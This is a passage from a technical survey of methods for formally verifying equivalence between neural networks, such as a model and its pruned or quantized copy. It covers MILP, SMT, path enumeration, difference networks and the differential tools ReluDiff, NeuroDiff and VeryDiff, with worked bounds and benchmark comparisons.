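| Inactive | Inactive | x2 ≥ x1 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.9·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | x1 − x2 | 0.1 |
| Active | Active | x2 ≤ 0.9·x1 | 0.1·x1 | 0.1 |
| Inactive | Active | Only at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

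The answer, 0.1, is exact. Each additional unstable neuron in either network doubles the number of combinations, although a good solver can discard many of them early.

Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz published a MILP method for pairs of networks in 2020. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues report in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that it works well for small pairs, such as two digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLUs in total. The method can also find how far the input may move from a given point before the two networks stop being equivalent.

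SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers check whether logical formulas that contain arithmetic can be satisfied. Here, the formula states that each ReLU with input z and output y has either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. The user adds the claim that the two networks' outputs differ by at least ε. If the solver proves that no input satisfies the whole formula, the networks are ε-equivalent. Any input that does satisfy it is a counterexample.

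Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, used the solver Z3 on a laptop to check whether two networks were equivalent. When the two networks were identical, Z3 confirmed their equivalence for networks with up to 5.6 million parameters, taking about 25 minutes for the largest. But the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which suggests that Z3 was simplifying two copies of the same formula and did little searching.

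A further experiment supports that reading. Eleftheriadis and his co-authors compared a 7,960-parameter digit classifier with a slightly altered copy. With one parameter altered, Z3 took 30 seconds to prove that no output differed by more than 10, but it could not prove within 10 minutes that both networks always choose the same class. With two parameters altered, it timed out on every question.

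They had similar trouble with a realistic case of retraining, in which they compared three versions of a lane-keeping controller trained for 30, 35 and 40 passes over the data. The controller has six inputs and outputs a steering angle between −1.04 and 1.04 radians. Z3 needed about two seconds to show that the versions are not exactly equal, but it timed out when checking whether their outputs stay within 0.5 radians of each other, which is nearly a quarter of the steering range.

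Geometric path enumeration pushes sets of inputs through a network and cuts a set in two whenever it crosses a crease. Teuber and colleagues extended the method to pairs of networks in 2021. For f and g, the square first goes through f, which cuts it into two triangles along x1 = x2. Both triangles then go through g, which leaves the upper one whole and cuts the lower one along x2 = 0.9·x1. Both networks are affine on each of the three resulting pieces, so the tool can subtract their formulas and maximise the result.

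The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the problem is worse when the networks are similar. The piece between the two creases has an area of 0.05, which would shrink to 0.0005 with a weight of 0.999 in g. A network and its rounded copy produce thin pieces like this at many neurons. Each one adds work, and very thin pieces also cause numerical errors. Teuber and his co-authors saw a solver return drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on earlier queries. Their tool therefore uses exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

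To produce fewer pieces, the tool relaxes ReLUs where it can and splits only if the resulting bound is too loose. This reduced the time for nine pairs of networks from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. Four of the pairs each consisted of an ACAS Xu network and a retrained or smaller copy, and the tool proved each pair equivalent to within 0.05 in under six minutes. The MILP method exceeded its three-hour limit on three of these four. But it was faster on four of the five pairs of digit classifiers with 64 inputs. Both tools worked on limited input regions, which the researchers had sized to be difficult for the exact version of path enumeration.

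Finding counterexamples was much easier. In a test on 900 regions that each contained one, with a limit of two minutes per region, path enumeration found 890 and the better of two MILP variants found 315.

### Why no method is fast on every pair

Teuber and colleagues also proved in the 2021 paper that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Their proof turns any question about whether some input to a single network N satisfies a given list of linear conditions on the network's input and output into a question about a pair of networks. Researchers already knew that the single-network problem was NP-complete.

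The first network of the pair is N itself. The second is N with an extra term added to its output, built in these steps:

1. For each condition, written as c·v ≤ b, compute max(0, c·v − b + ε).
2. Take the largest of these values and call it m. ReLUs can do this, since the larger of two non-negative numbers p and q is ReLU(p + ReLU(q − p)).
3. Add max(0, 2ε − m) to the output of N.

If an input meets every condition, m is at most ε, so the extra term is at least ε. If it violates at least one condition, m is above ε and the extra term is below ε. The two networks are therefore ε-equivalent exactly when no input meets all the conditions.

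For example, suppose N is f, ε is 0.1, and the question is whether f reaches 1.9 in the unit square, so the condition is 1.9 − f ≤ 0. At (1, 0), f is 2, so m is 0 and the extra term is 0.2. This exceeds ε, so the two networks are not 0.1-equivalent and the answer is yes. If the question is instead whether f reaches 2.2, m is at least 0.2 throughout the square, because f never exceeds 2. The extra term is then always 0, so the networks agree and the answer is no.

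A method that is fast for every pair of networks would thus also be fast for every individual network, and nobody expects to find such a method. The second network in this construction contains the first one unchanged, so the worst case remains hard even when the two networks share most of their structure.

Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that Top-1 equivalence, where both classifiers must choose the same class everywhere, is also coNP-complete. The earlier proof did not carry over directly, because a change of class requires one score to be strictly higher than another. So they first showed that verifying a single network remains NP-complete when all the conditions are strict inequalities, then reduced that problem to Top-1 equivalence.

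Many controllers have only a few inputs, which makes the problem somewhat easier. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^(h·d) affine pieces. For an ACAS Xu network, with 5 inputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, this bound is 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far below the 10^90 activation patterns counted when the input dimension is ignored, but still too many to enumerate. Placing two such networks side by side doubles n and raises the bound to 10^60.

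Froese and colleagues show that in the worst case one can't do much better than this enumeration. Under standard assumptions, they rule out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the network's size with a fixed exponent, even if the running time can grow arbitrarily fast with d. The exponent of the network's size therefore has to depend on d. Keeping d constant does not help either if the number of layers can grow. Their results are about single networks, but the reduction above leaves the number of inputs unchanged, so the same limits apply to pairs.

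These results don't make a particular pair hard to compare, just as the 10^51 possible pieces don't stop current tools from settling the standard ACAS Xu questions. They do mean that a method for pairs has to exploit something real pairs have in common, such as nearly equal weights.

### The case for the difference network

The difference network doesn't exploit nearly equal weights, but it makes few assumptions about the two models. A user can compare a ten-layer teacher with a three-layer student if both accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of output. ReluDiff can't handle that pair, because it matches each neuron with a counterpart in the other network. The difference network also benefits from every improvement to general verifiers, including faster GPU code, better slopes and cutting planes.

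Merging the two networks into one has drawbacks besides the independent errors. Teuber and colleagues rejected it for path enumeration in 2021 because it makes the weight matrices larger and requires padding when the networks have different depths. For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons become one layer of 2,000. Multiplying two matrices of that size takes four times as much work as doing the multiplications separately for each network, unless the software skips the zeros.

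Habeeb and Prabhakar's abstract in the NASA Formal Methods Symposium's *Program for Wednesday, June 5th* (2024) describes a way to transform a pair of networks so that standard reachability tools can check whether their outputs stay within ε of each other. These tools compute the set of outputs a network can produce. Habeeb and Prabhakar compared several of them with one another and with other algorithms for the same problem, and reported benefits for their method.

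*Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) extended the idea to controllers that steer a physical system. This setting is harder because a controller's output affects the next input it receives. After the first step, two controllers may receive different inputs, so a bound on their difference at equal inputs isn't enough by itself.

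Teuber and colleagues replied in their 2024 paper that specialised tools still outperform general ones on networks "with similar weight structures". Their main evidence is that their own tool was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN on the pruned particle-physics networks. This is a strong reply for pruned, rounded or lightly retrained models, but it leaves the question open for pairs with different architectures. Those pairs have no matching neurons to compare, so the difference network remains a reasonable choice for them.

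### Putting two networks in one query

Until recently, users of standard verifiers had to build the merged network themselves, because version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier can't easily share bounds between the two halves of a merged network, and that it checks the merged file instead of the files that the developers will deploy.

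With version 2.0, released in December 2025, users no longer have to merge the networks. For f and g, the user declares both networks and requires their inputs to be equal and lie in the unit square, and their outputs to differ by at least 0.15. If no input meets these conditions, the gap is below 0.15 everywhere in the square. The user can also declare that one network is "isomorphic-to" the other, meaning it has the same structure but different weights. Roy and her co-authors intend this for retrained and quantized models, and expect verifiers to work much faster by transferring bounds from one network to the other.

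The format does not allow a query to compare a 32-bit number with a 16-bit one. If the original and compressed models use different number types, a user can't directly state that their inputs are equal or compare their outputs. The user can declare everything as real numbers instead, but the verifier may then ignore rounding errors.

A verifier also has to support the new format before anyone can use it this way. In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) offered tool developers free software for reading the new queries and planned to have a team of students help with the upgrades. However, a verifier that can read a query about two networks but merges them internally will still produce the independent errors described above.

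## Bounding the difference layer by layer

Differential verification subtracts at every layer, not only at the end, and so avoids most of the difference network's independent errors. It pairs each neuron of the first network with its counterpart in the second and computes a range for the gap between their values. The calculation starts at the inputs, where the gap is 0.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced this approach for neural networks with ReluDiff, the tool that recognised two identical networks in under a second. Two later tools, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff, use the same two basic rules, one for affine layers and one for ReLUs, but lose less information at the ReLUs.

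### The affine step

Let y be the activations of some layer in the second network, and let d be the difference at that layer, so that the first network's activations are y + d. The next affine layer computes W1·(y + d) + b1 in the first network and W2·y + b2 in the second. Subtracting the two gives

new difference = W1·d + (W1 − W2)·y + (b1 − b2).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The other two terms are the new difference that this layer's weights and constants create. The formula is an identity, so this step adds no error.

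A tool still needs bounds on y, so it runs an ordinary single-network analysis alongside the differential one. The single-network analysis has relaxation errors too, but the differential analysis multiplies them by W1 − W2, which is small when the networks are similar. Suppose retraining had also changed the last-layer weight on g's unstable ReLU from 1 to 0.9. The affine rule would then add 0.1·ReLU(0.9·x1 − x2) to the difference, and that ReLU's error symbol e4 would have a coefficient of 0.024, compared with 0.213 in the difference network.

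For f and g as they stand, the inputs are equal, so d starts at 0. Only one weight in the first layer differs, by 0.1. The difference is therefore 0 for the pair of neurons that compute x1 + x2, and 0.1·x1 for the other pair. (The same rule also covers a single network that receives two different inputs. In that case W1 − W2 is 0, and the initial d is not.)

### The ReLU step

After the affine layer, the tool has to bound ReLU(y + d) − ReLU(y). A ReLU never reverses the order of two inputs or increases the distance between them, so the output difference lies between 0 and d, whichever sign d has:

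min(0, d) ≤ ReLU(y + d) − ReLU(y) ≤ max(0, d).

This holds for every y, so the bound depends only on the size of d, not on how wide the neuron's own range is or whether the neuron is unstable.

In f and g, the second pair of neurons has d = 0.1·x1, which is never negative. After the ReLU, the pair's difference is between 0 and 0.1·x1. The last layer adds the two neurons with weight 1 in both networks, so W1 − W2 is 0 and the layer passes the difference on unchanged. The certified range for f − g is [0, 0.1], which is exact. The best range from the difference network was [−0.47, 0.55].

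Unlike the difference network's bound, this bound also shrinks as the networks become more alike. With a weight of 0.999 in g, the bound falls to 0.001. When f is compared with itself, d is 0 at every neuron and the certified difference is 0, without any splitting.

### Nine combinations of signs

The inequality above is a fallback for the hardest case. Each neuron of a pair may be inactive, active or unstable over the region, which gives nine combinations. In most of them, a tool can do better. Write z = y + d for the input to the first network's ReLU:

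| First network | Second network | Output difference | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | None |
| Active | Inactive | z | None |
| Inactive | Active | −y | None |
| Active | Active | d | None |
| Unstable | Inactive | ReLU(z) | The first network's own relaxation error |
| Inactive | Unstable | −ReLU(y) | The second network's own relaxation error |
| Unstable | Active | d + ReLU(−z) | A new error |
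| Active | Unstable | d − ReLU(−y) | A new error |
| Unstable | Unstable | Between min(0, d) and max(0, d) | A new error |

The four combinations without an unstable neuron involve no approximation. If one neuron is inactive and the other unstable, the difference is the unstable neuron's output, up to sign, so VeryDiff reuses the relaxation it has already computed for that neuron's network.

When one neuron is active and the other unstable, the output difference splits into d and a single nonlinear term. If the second neuron is active, ReLU(y) = y = z − d, so the output difference is ReLU(z) − z + d. Since ReLU(z) − z = ReLU(−z), this equals d + ReLU(−z). The tool only has to relax ReLU(−z), which is small for similar networks because y is positive and z can therefore fall below 0 by at most |d|.

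If both neurons are unstable, no straight-line formula gives the exact difference. The three tools differ mainly in how they enclose it.

### Constant bounds and tilted planes

ReluDiff stores the difference as a pair of linear expressions in the network's inputs while both neurons are stable. When either neuron is unstable, ReluDiff usually replaces at least one expression with a constant.

The first layer of an example by Paulsen and colleagues shows the effect. One neuron computes 1.9·x1 − 2.1·x2 in the original network and 2·x1 − 2·x2 in the rounded copy, with x1 in [4, 6] and x2 in [1, 5]. The copy minus the original is 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2, which lies in [0.5, 1.1]. Both neurons are unstable, so after the ReLU the tool keeps only the constant bounds [0, 1.1]. Even so, its final bound is [−0.53, 6.81], compared with [−21.36, 19.13] from a merged network for the same pair.

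ReluDiff's upper limit was looser than necessary when both neurons are unstable and d can have either sign. The tool used the second neuron's largest value, although the largest value of d is also a valid limit and often far smaller. According to a footnote, Paulsen and his co-authors had not yet proved the tighter limit when they submitted the paper.

Constant bounds don't record how values depend on the inputs, so shared terms can't cancel. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) therefore replaces the constants with linear expressions. The output difference depends on both y and d, so its graph is a surface in three dimensions. ReluDiff encloses that surface between two horizontal planes, while NeuroDiff uses planes that rise with d.

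Suppose d ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The upper plane has to stay above max(0, d), which is simply ReLU(d). The straight line that does this is the upper line from the single-network relaxation, with d in place of the neuron's input:

upper plane: u(d − l)/(u − l)

lower plane: −l(d − u)/(u − l).

The lower plane is similarly a line that stays below min(0, d). If d can't change sign, one plane is d and the other is 0.

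Paulsen and Wang illustrate this with another small network and its rounded copy, with x1 and x2 in [−2, 2]. For one pair of hidden neurons, d = 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2, which ranges over [−0.4, 0.4]. ReluDiff would keep the constants −0.4 and 0.4 as bounds, which are 0.8 apart. NeuroDiff's bounds are the planes 0.05·x1 − 0.05·x2 + 0.2 and 0.05·x1 − 0.05·x2 − 0.2, which are 0.4 apart and still depend on the inputs.

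After two hidden layers, the bounds on the output difference are as follows:

| Method | Bound | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately, then subtracting | [−21.83, 21.12] | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff's constants | [−3.11, 2.56] | 5.67 |
| NeuroDiff's tilted planes | [−1.97, 1.42] | 3.39 |
| Tilted planes and extra symbols | [−1.65, 1.18] | 2.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from tracking differences. The refinements halve what is left, which matters more in deep networks because each layer can amplify the previous layer's errors.

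### Symbols for hidden neurons

The last row of that table depends on a further idea, which we can illustrate by adding a layer to f and g. Let s be x1 + x2 and let p be the output of the unstable ReLU in either network. Both networks get a second hidden layer with the neurons s + p + 1 and p + 1, and each network outputs the first neuron minus half the second. The added 1 keeps both neurons active. The output is s + 0.5·p + 0.5, so the true difference between the networks is half the difference in p, or [0, 0.05].

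Constant bounds give [0, 0.1] for each of the two new neurons. The last layer subtracts half of the second range from the first, which gives [−0.05, 0.1]. The upper limit combines the largest difference at the first neuron with the smallest at the second, although both come from the same p. Tilted planes have the same problem here, because they put each difference between 0 and 0.1·x1 and the subtraction still treats the two as unrelated.

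NeuroDiff can instead represent the difference in p by a new variable x3, which lies between 0 and 0.1·x1. Each of the two new neurons then differs by exactly x3, so the output differs by x3 − 0.5·x3 = 0.5·x3. This gives the exact bound [0, 0.05].

NeuroDiff caps the number of these symbols because each one makes the matrices larger and the analysis slower. New symbols can also displace old ones. If a symbol in the second layer referred to x3, the tool would have to look up one symbol inside another. To avoid this, it first replaces x3 with its limits, so x3 can no longer cancel later. NeuroDiff therefore gives priority to the earliest layers, where errors have the most layers left to grow through. The cap is the number of unstable neurons in the first layer, plus half of those in the second, a third of those in the third, and so on. A network with 100 unstable neurons in each of four layers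 would get at most 208 symbols.

The planes and the symbols work much better together than separately. Paulsen and Wang tested them on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, letting every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 grey levels. They measured the average bound after a single pass, without splitting the input region. The baseline, ReluDiff+, is ReluDiff with better single-network bounds, and it gave 3.80. Adding only the symbols gave 3.77, adding only the planes gave 2.39, and adding both gave 1.30. When pixels could change by only 3 grey levels, the symbols alone helped about as much as the planes alone. Paulsen and Wang attribute this to the larger share of stable neurons in small regions.

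VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, goes further and gives every new error its own symbol. It computes three zonotopes side by side, one for each network and a differential zonotope for the difference. All three use the same symbols for the shared input. The differential zonotope may also contain the error symbols of both networks and its own from ReLU pairs.

For two unstable neurons with d in [l, u], VeryDiff first computes

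λ = u/(u − l), limited to the range from 0 to 1

μ = 0.5·max(−l, u)

ν = λ·max(0, −l)

and then replaces the difference with

λ·d + ν − μ + μ·e_new.

The new error is at most the size of the largest difference, however wide the two neurons' ranges are. For the pair in NeuroDiff's example, where d ranges over [−0.4, 0.4], the rule produces the same two planes that NeuroDiff uses.

For f and g with one hidden layer, it does slightly worse. There d = 0.05 + 0.05·e1, with range [0, 0.1], so λ = 1, μ = 0.05 and ν = 0. The output difference becomes

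0.05·e1 + 0.05·e5,

where e5 is the new symbol. Its range is [−0.1, 0.1] instead of [0, 0.1].

The lower limit is loose because a zonotope's two bounding planes have to be parallel. The upper plane is d, so the lower one must have the same slope. To never exceed 0, it has to be d − 0.1, which reaches −0.1 when x1 is 0. A slope of 0 would have given the exact range [0, 0.1], but it would have removed e1 and with it the link to the input. The looser lower limit does not affect a check for ε-equivalence, since the largest absolute difference is 0.1 either way.

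With the extra layer, the symbols pay off. Both new neurons differ by 0.05·e1 + 0.05·e5. Subtracting half leaves 0.025·e1 + 0.025·e5, so the gap is at most 0.05, which is again the true maximum. These are the bounds on f − g for both versions of the pair:

| Method | One hidden layer | With the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference network, zonotope | [−0.50, 0.57] | [−0.25, 0.29] |
| Constant bounds | [0, 0.10] | [−0.05, 0.10] |
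| Tilted planes | [0, 0.10] | [−0.05, 0.10] |
| Tilted planes and one extra symbol | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.05] |
| Differential zonotope | [−0.10, 0.10] | [−0.05, 0.05] |
| True range | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.05] |

NeuroDiff's version with a symbol gives the tightest bounds on this pair. But it has to choose in advance which neurons get a symbol, and it may erase earlier symbols when it adds later ones. VeryDiff doesn't have to make this choice, but it needs a larger matrix. On the ACAS Xu networks, the differential zonotope made the typical run slower on questions that VeryDiff could also solve without it.

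VeryDiff avoids some of that computation by dropping the symbols for inputs that can't change. If only 15 pixels of a digit image can vary, it starts with 15 symbols instead of 784.

### Splitting where the networks differ

When a bound is too loose, all three tools split the input region in half along one input dimension. ReluDiff first tests a fixed number of concrete inputs, in case one of them is a counterexample.

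Single-network tools such as ReluVal split the range of the input that most influences the output. Paulsen et al. point out that this can be the wrong choice for a pair of networks, because an input may change both outputs a lot without changing the difference between them. ReluDiff therefore chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the difference.

To choose which input's interval to split, ReluDiff works backwards from the output to find a range for each network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. An unstable neuron may or may not pass a change on, so its contribution is a range that includes 0. ReluDiff then scores each input by subtracting the two networks' gradients and multiplying the result by the width of the input's current interval, because splitting a very narrow interval would achieve little even if the gradient there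 is large. It splits the input with the highest score.

In an example from the ReluDiff paper, x1 has an interval of width 1.5 and x2 one of width 1. For the first network alone, the gradient is 1.1 for x1 and between −0.5 and 0 for x2. ReluVal's scores are 1.65 and 0.5, so it would split x1. But the gradients of the two networks differ by 0.1 for x1 and by anything from −0.5 to 1 for x2. The scores for the difference are 0.15 and 1, so ReluDiff splits x2.

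The score is an imperfect guide to which input to split. ReluDiff computes the two gradient ranges separately before subtracting them, so the result can be loose in the same way as subtracting two output ranges. For f and g, both inputs score 1, so the score doesn't help choose between them. A poor choice makes the proof take longer but can't make it wrong, because the two halves always cover the whole region.

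VeryDiff chooses which input to split by adding each input's direct influence on the two networks' outputs to its indirect influence through unstable neurons, which a split may make stable. Because this score measures the effect on both outputs rather than on their difference, VeryDiff could choose an input that strongly affects both outputs but barely changes their difference, a mistake that ReluDiff was designed to avoid. Teuber and his co-authors found that their score worked better than simpler ones in preliminary tests, but left a proper comparison to future work.

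Tighter bounds greatly reduce the number of splits, since each extra level of splitting can double the number of pieces. On one ACAS Xu property, checked on 42 networks, ReluDiff needed an average depth of about 14 splits and ReluVal about 29. In total, ReluDiff examined 66,000 pieces and ReluVal more than 66 million.

### What the tools have proved

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three classifiers for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and one network that recognises human activities from a phone's motion sensors. They produced each second network by cutting the weights from 32 bits to 16. The baselines, ReluVal and DeepPoly, received the merged difference network. Each question had a limit of 30 minutes. These are the numbers of proofs:

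| Networks and regions | Questions | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, standard regions | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel may change by 3 grey levels | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, three pixels may take any value | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity recognition, every input may change by 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff's advantage over the two baselines is largest when every input can vary. On the digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, it proved the bound in all 100 cases in 78 seconds, while both baselines timed out on every case. On the classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, it proved only 22 of 100. When only three pixels can change, the baselines do almost as well as ReluDiff.

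The test favours ReluDiff in two ways. The networks being compared are nearly identical, since reducing a weight to 16 bits usually changes it by less than 0.1%. ReluDiff also checks only one output, the score of the target class, so its proofs don't bound changes in the other scores. The tolerances were 0.05 for the ACAS Xu networks, whose scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 for the digit classifiers, whose scores typically lie between −10 and 10.

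Paulsen and Wang asked harder questions about the same 49 pairs. With a tolerance of 0.01 on ACAS Xu, NeuroDiff left 5 questions undecided and ReluDiff+ left 52. On the largest digit classifier, NeuroDiff handled changes of up to 6 grey levels per pixel, whereas ReluDiff+'s performance began to decline at 4. When 24 pixels could take any value, NeuroDiff produced proofs for 99 of 100 questions and ReluDiff+ for one.

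Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on larger weight changes and against stronger competitors. They took pruned networks from earlier work and checked the standard form of ε-equivalence, which covers all outputs. In the ACAS Xu pairs, pruning had removed between 5% and 30% of the second network's neurons, and the tolerance was again 0.05. The digit questions all compared one classifier, which had two layers of 100 neurons, with a copy missing 5% of those neurons, and the tolerance was 1. In some regions every pixel could change by 3 to 6 grey levels, and in others between 15 and 24 pixels could take any value.

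| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: refuted | Digits: proved | Digits: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| Geometric path enumeration | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILP | 16 | 3 | not reported | not reported |
| Total questions | 306 | 306 | 701 | 701 |

(Marabou is another general verifier, and the fastest at VNN-COMP 2024 among those that need no GPU.)

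VeryDiff settled all but three of the ACAS Xu questions. On the digit questions, it proved twice as many pairs equivalent as α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN found 48 more counterexamples. Teuber and his co-authors suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because of its adversarial attacks, which search directly for inputs that violate the claim. Path enumeration also found more counterexamples than VeryDiff, though it proved none of these pairs equivalent. Someone who expects the two networks to differ would do well to run an attack first and then use VeryDiff on the questions the attack doesn't settle. Many would still remain undecided, since VeryDiff failed to settle 287 of the 701 digit questions.

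On digit questions that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 517 times faster than α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu, it was typically 15 times faster. However, α,β-CROWN's settings for the digit networks reserve 80% of its time for tightening the ranges of individual neurons, even on easy questions. Teuber and his co-authors warn that this may exaggerate the digit speedup, but they consider the number of solved questions accurate.

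The hardware may have affected the counts as well. Every tool ran on a single processor thread with two minutes per question, but α,β-CROWN normally runs on a GPU. VeryDiff did better under these limits, though α,β-CROWN might have proved more on a GPU.

Comparing VeryDiff with a modified version of itself avoids these problems. Teuber and colleagues switched off the differential zonotope and instead subtracted the two networks' zonotopes at the end, which is the same calculation as for the difference network. They kept everything else the same. On the digit questions, the full version produced 352 proofs instead of about 23, an increase of 1,430%. Nearly all of its success on these questions is therefore due to tracking the difference.

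VeryDiff's lead over NeuroDiff is smaller, as NeuroDiff was already much faster than the general verifiers of 2020. NeuroDiff, like ReluDiff, checks a single output, so Teuber and his co-authors compared VeryDiff with it on that easier property. VeryDiff completed proofs for 169 ACAS Xu questions, compared with NeuroDiff's 121, and for 457 digit questions, only about 11% more than NeuroDiff's 410.

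### Where the advantage ends

All of these tools require each neuron in one network to be matched with a neuron in the other. Pruning, rounding and light retraining preserve this matching. If pruning has removed some neurons, the user can replace them with neurons whose weights are all 0. The two networks must also have the same number of layers.

A wrong pairing can make the bound much looser, even if the networks are nearly the same. Swapping the two hidden neurons of g does not change its output for any input. But the tool would then compare x1 + x2 with 0.9·x1 − x2, whose difference can be as high as 2.1, and x1 − x2 with x1 + x2, whose difference can be as low as −2. Constant bounds would give [−2, 2.1] for f − g instead of [0, 0.1]. Here a user can swap the neurons back, but two networks that started training from different random weights may have no good pairing.

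The advantage over the difference network also shrinks as the weights move apart. For the original pair, the largest gap that each method allows depends on the weight of x1 in g's unstable neuron:

| Weight in g | True maximum gap | Layer by layer | Difference network, zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

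At a weight of 0, g's neuron is never active, so the output difference is f's ReLU and comparing the neurons doesn't help. Teuber and colleagues expect the same effect in real networks and give the build-up of ReLU errors over many layers as another reason for smaller speedups. The layer-by-layer bound is exact in every row here only because the networks have a single hidden layer. In a deeper pair, each layer multiplies the errors it receives by W1, which doesn't get smaller as the networks become more alike.

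Splitting can't always make up for loose bounds. Paulsen and his co-authors designed ReluDiff for control software, whose networks have few inputs, and they leave open whether halving one input at a time works elsewhere. For an image in which all 784 pixels may change, one split narrows the range of only one pixel. VeryDiff has the same limitation, and Teuber and his co-authors do not claim that it is complete.

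A tight bound on the difference in scores does not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same class unless the claim also accounts for the first classifier's confidence.

The three tools handle only ReLU networks, but the idea behind them is more general. The ReLU step works because a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. The slope of tanh is also in that range, so the same inequality holds. The slope of the sigmoid function never exceeds 0.25, so the output difference is at most a quarter of d. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, has slopes between about −0.13 and 1.13. For positive d, its output difference lies between about −0.13·d and 1.13·d, a slightly wider range than for a ReLU. Both ReLU papers from 2020 state that such extensions should be possible, but neither tests them.

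Teuber and colleagues also suggest adding differential bounds to general verifiers such as Marabou. The resulting tool could combine the small errors of the layer-by-layer method with the neuron splitting that VeryDiff lacks.

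## Which kind of agreement to certify

On the unit square, f and g never differ by more than 0.1. Whether that is close enough depends on how people use the output. If a controller outputs a steering angle, a gap of 0.1 changes the turn slightly. The user of a classifier usually looks only at which class has the highest score, so the same gap may change the predicted class or have no effect.

### Three properties

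Teuber and colleagues compare an original network f1 with a replacement f2 under three definitions:

- ε-equivalence: ‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖ < ε at every point x of the region.
- Top-1 equivalence: f1 and f2 give their highest score to the same class at every point of the region.
- δ-Top-1 equivalence: f1 and f2 choose the same class at every point of the region where f1 has a confidence of at least δ.

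Confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns the logits z_1, ..., z_n into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_n)).

The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The threshold δ must be at least 0.5 and below 1.

Two networks can satisfy the first property and fail the second. We can turn f and g into classifiers with two classes, A and B, where the logit for A is the network's output and the logit for B is always 1.95. At (1, 0), f gives A a logit of 2 and chooses A, while g gives it 1.9 and chooses B. The two classifiers disagree on 2.4% of the square, although no logit differs by more than 0.1 between them. More similar weights would not rule this out. With a weight of 0.999 in g, the outputs at (1, 0) are 2 and 1.999, and the classifiers would still disagree there if the logit for B were 1.9995.

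Two networks can also assign the same classes when their outputs are far apart. Adding 100 to every logit of a network changes neither its classes nor its probabilities, but every logit then differs from the original by 100 on every input. On the digit classifiers, Teuber and his co-authors found cases where only one of ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence held.

ReluDiff and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* bound only the logit for the correct class, which can miss a change in the predicted class. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 in both networks, while another class has 3 in the first and 8 in the second. The check passes, but the second network predicts the wrong class. To certify that both networks predict the same class, a user has to bound the other logits as well.

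### What a bound on the logits implies

Suppose a tool has proved that no logit differs by more than ε. This also limits how much the probabilities can change. The logarithm of a probability is

ln p_i = z_i − ln(e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_n)).

The first term changes by at most ε. In the second, each exponential is multiplied by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and therefore so is their sum. The logarithm of the sum then also changes by at most ε, so each log-probability changes by at most 2ε.

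The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p. It is the average of ln p_i − ln q_i, weighted by p_i. Each of these differences is at most 2ε, so their average is too. For small ε, Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter bound of ε²/2. With ε = 0.1, the two bounds are 0.2 and 0.005.

If each logit differs by at most ε between the two networks, they choose the same class on every input where the first network's margin exceeds 2ε. The margin is the lead of the highest logit over the next highest. It can shrink by at most 2ε, because the top logit can fall by at most ε and a rival can rise by at most ε.

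In the example, the logit for B is the same in both networks, so the margin changes by at most 0.1 instead of 0.2. This proves that f and g choose the same class on 92% of the square. They also agree on most of the remaining 8%, but the bound can't prove it. Where they disagree, their probabilities are close. At (1, 0), for example, f gives A a probability of 51.2% and g gives it 48.8%.

### Why a small difference doesn't prove Top-1 equivalence

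VeryDiff checks Top-1 equivalence by linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. For each ordered pair of classes k and j, it requires k to have the highest score in f1 and calculates how far j could be ahead of k in f2. The constraints come from the zonotopes for the two networks and the differential zonotope that connects them. If j cannot be ahead of k for any pair, the networks are Top-1 equivalent. With ten classes, this takes 90 calculations.

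Teuber and his co-authors expected the tighter bounds on the difference to help here, but found that they don't. Let m1 be the lead of k over j in f1, and m2 the same lead in f2. Suppose the difference bound shows that m2 is at most c lower than m1. All we know about m1 is that it is at least 0, because k is on top. So

m2 ≥ m1 − c ≥ −c,

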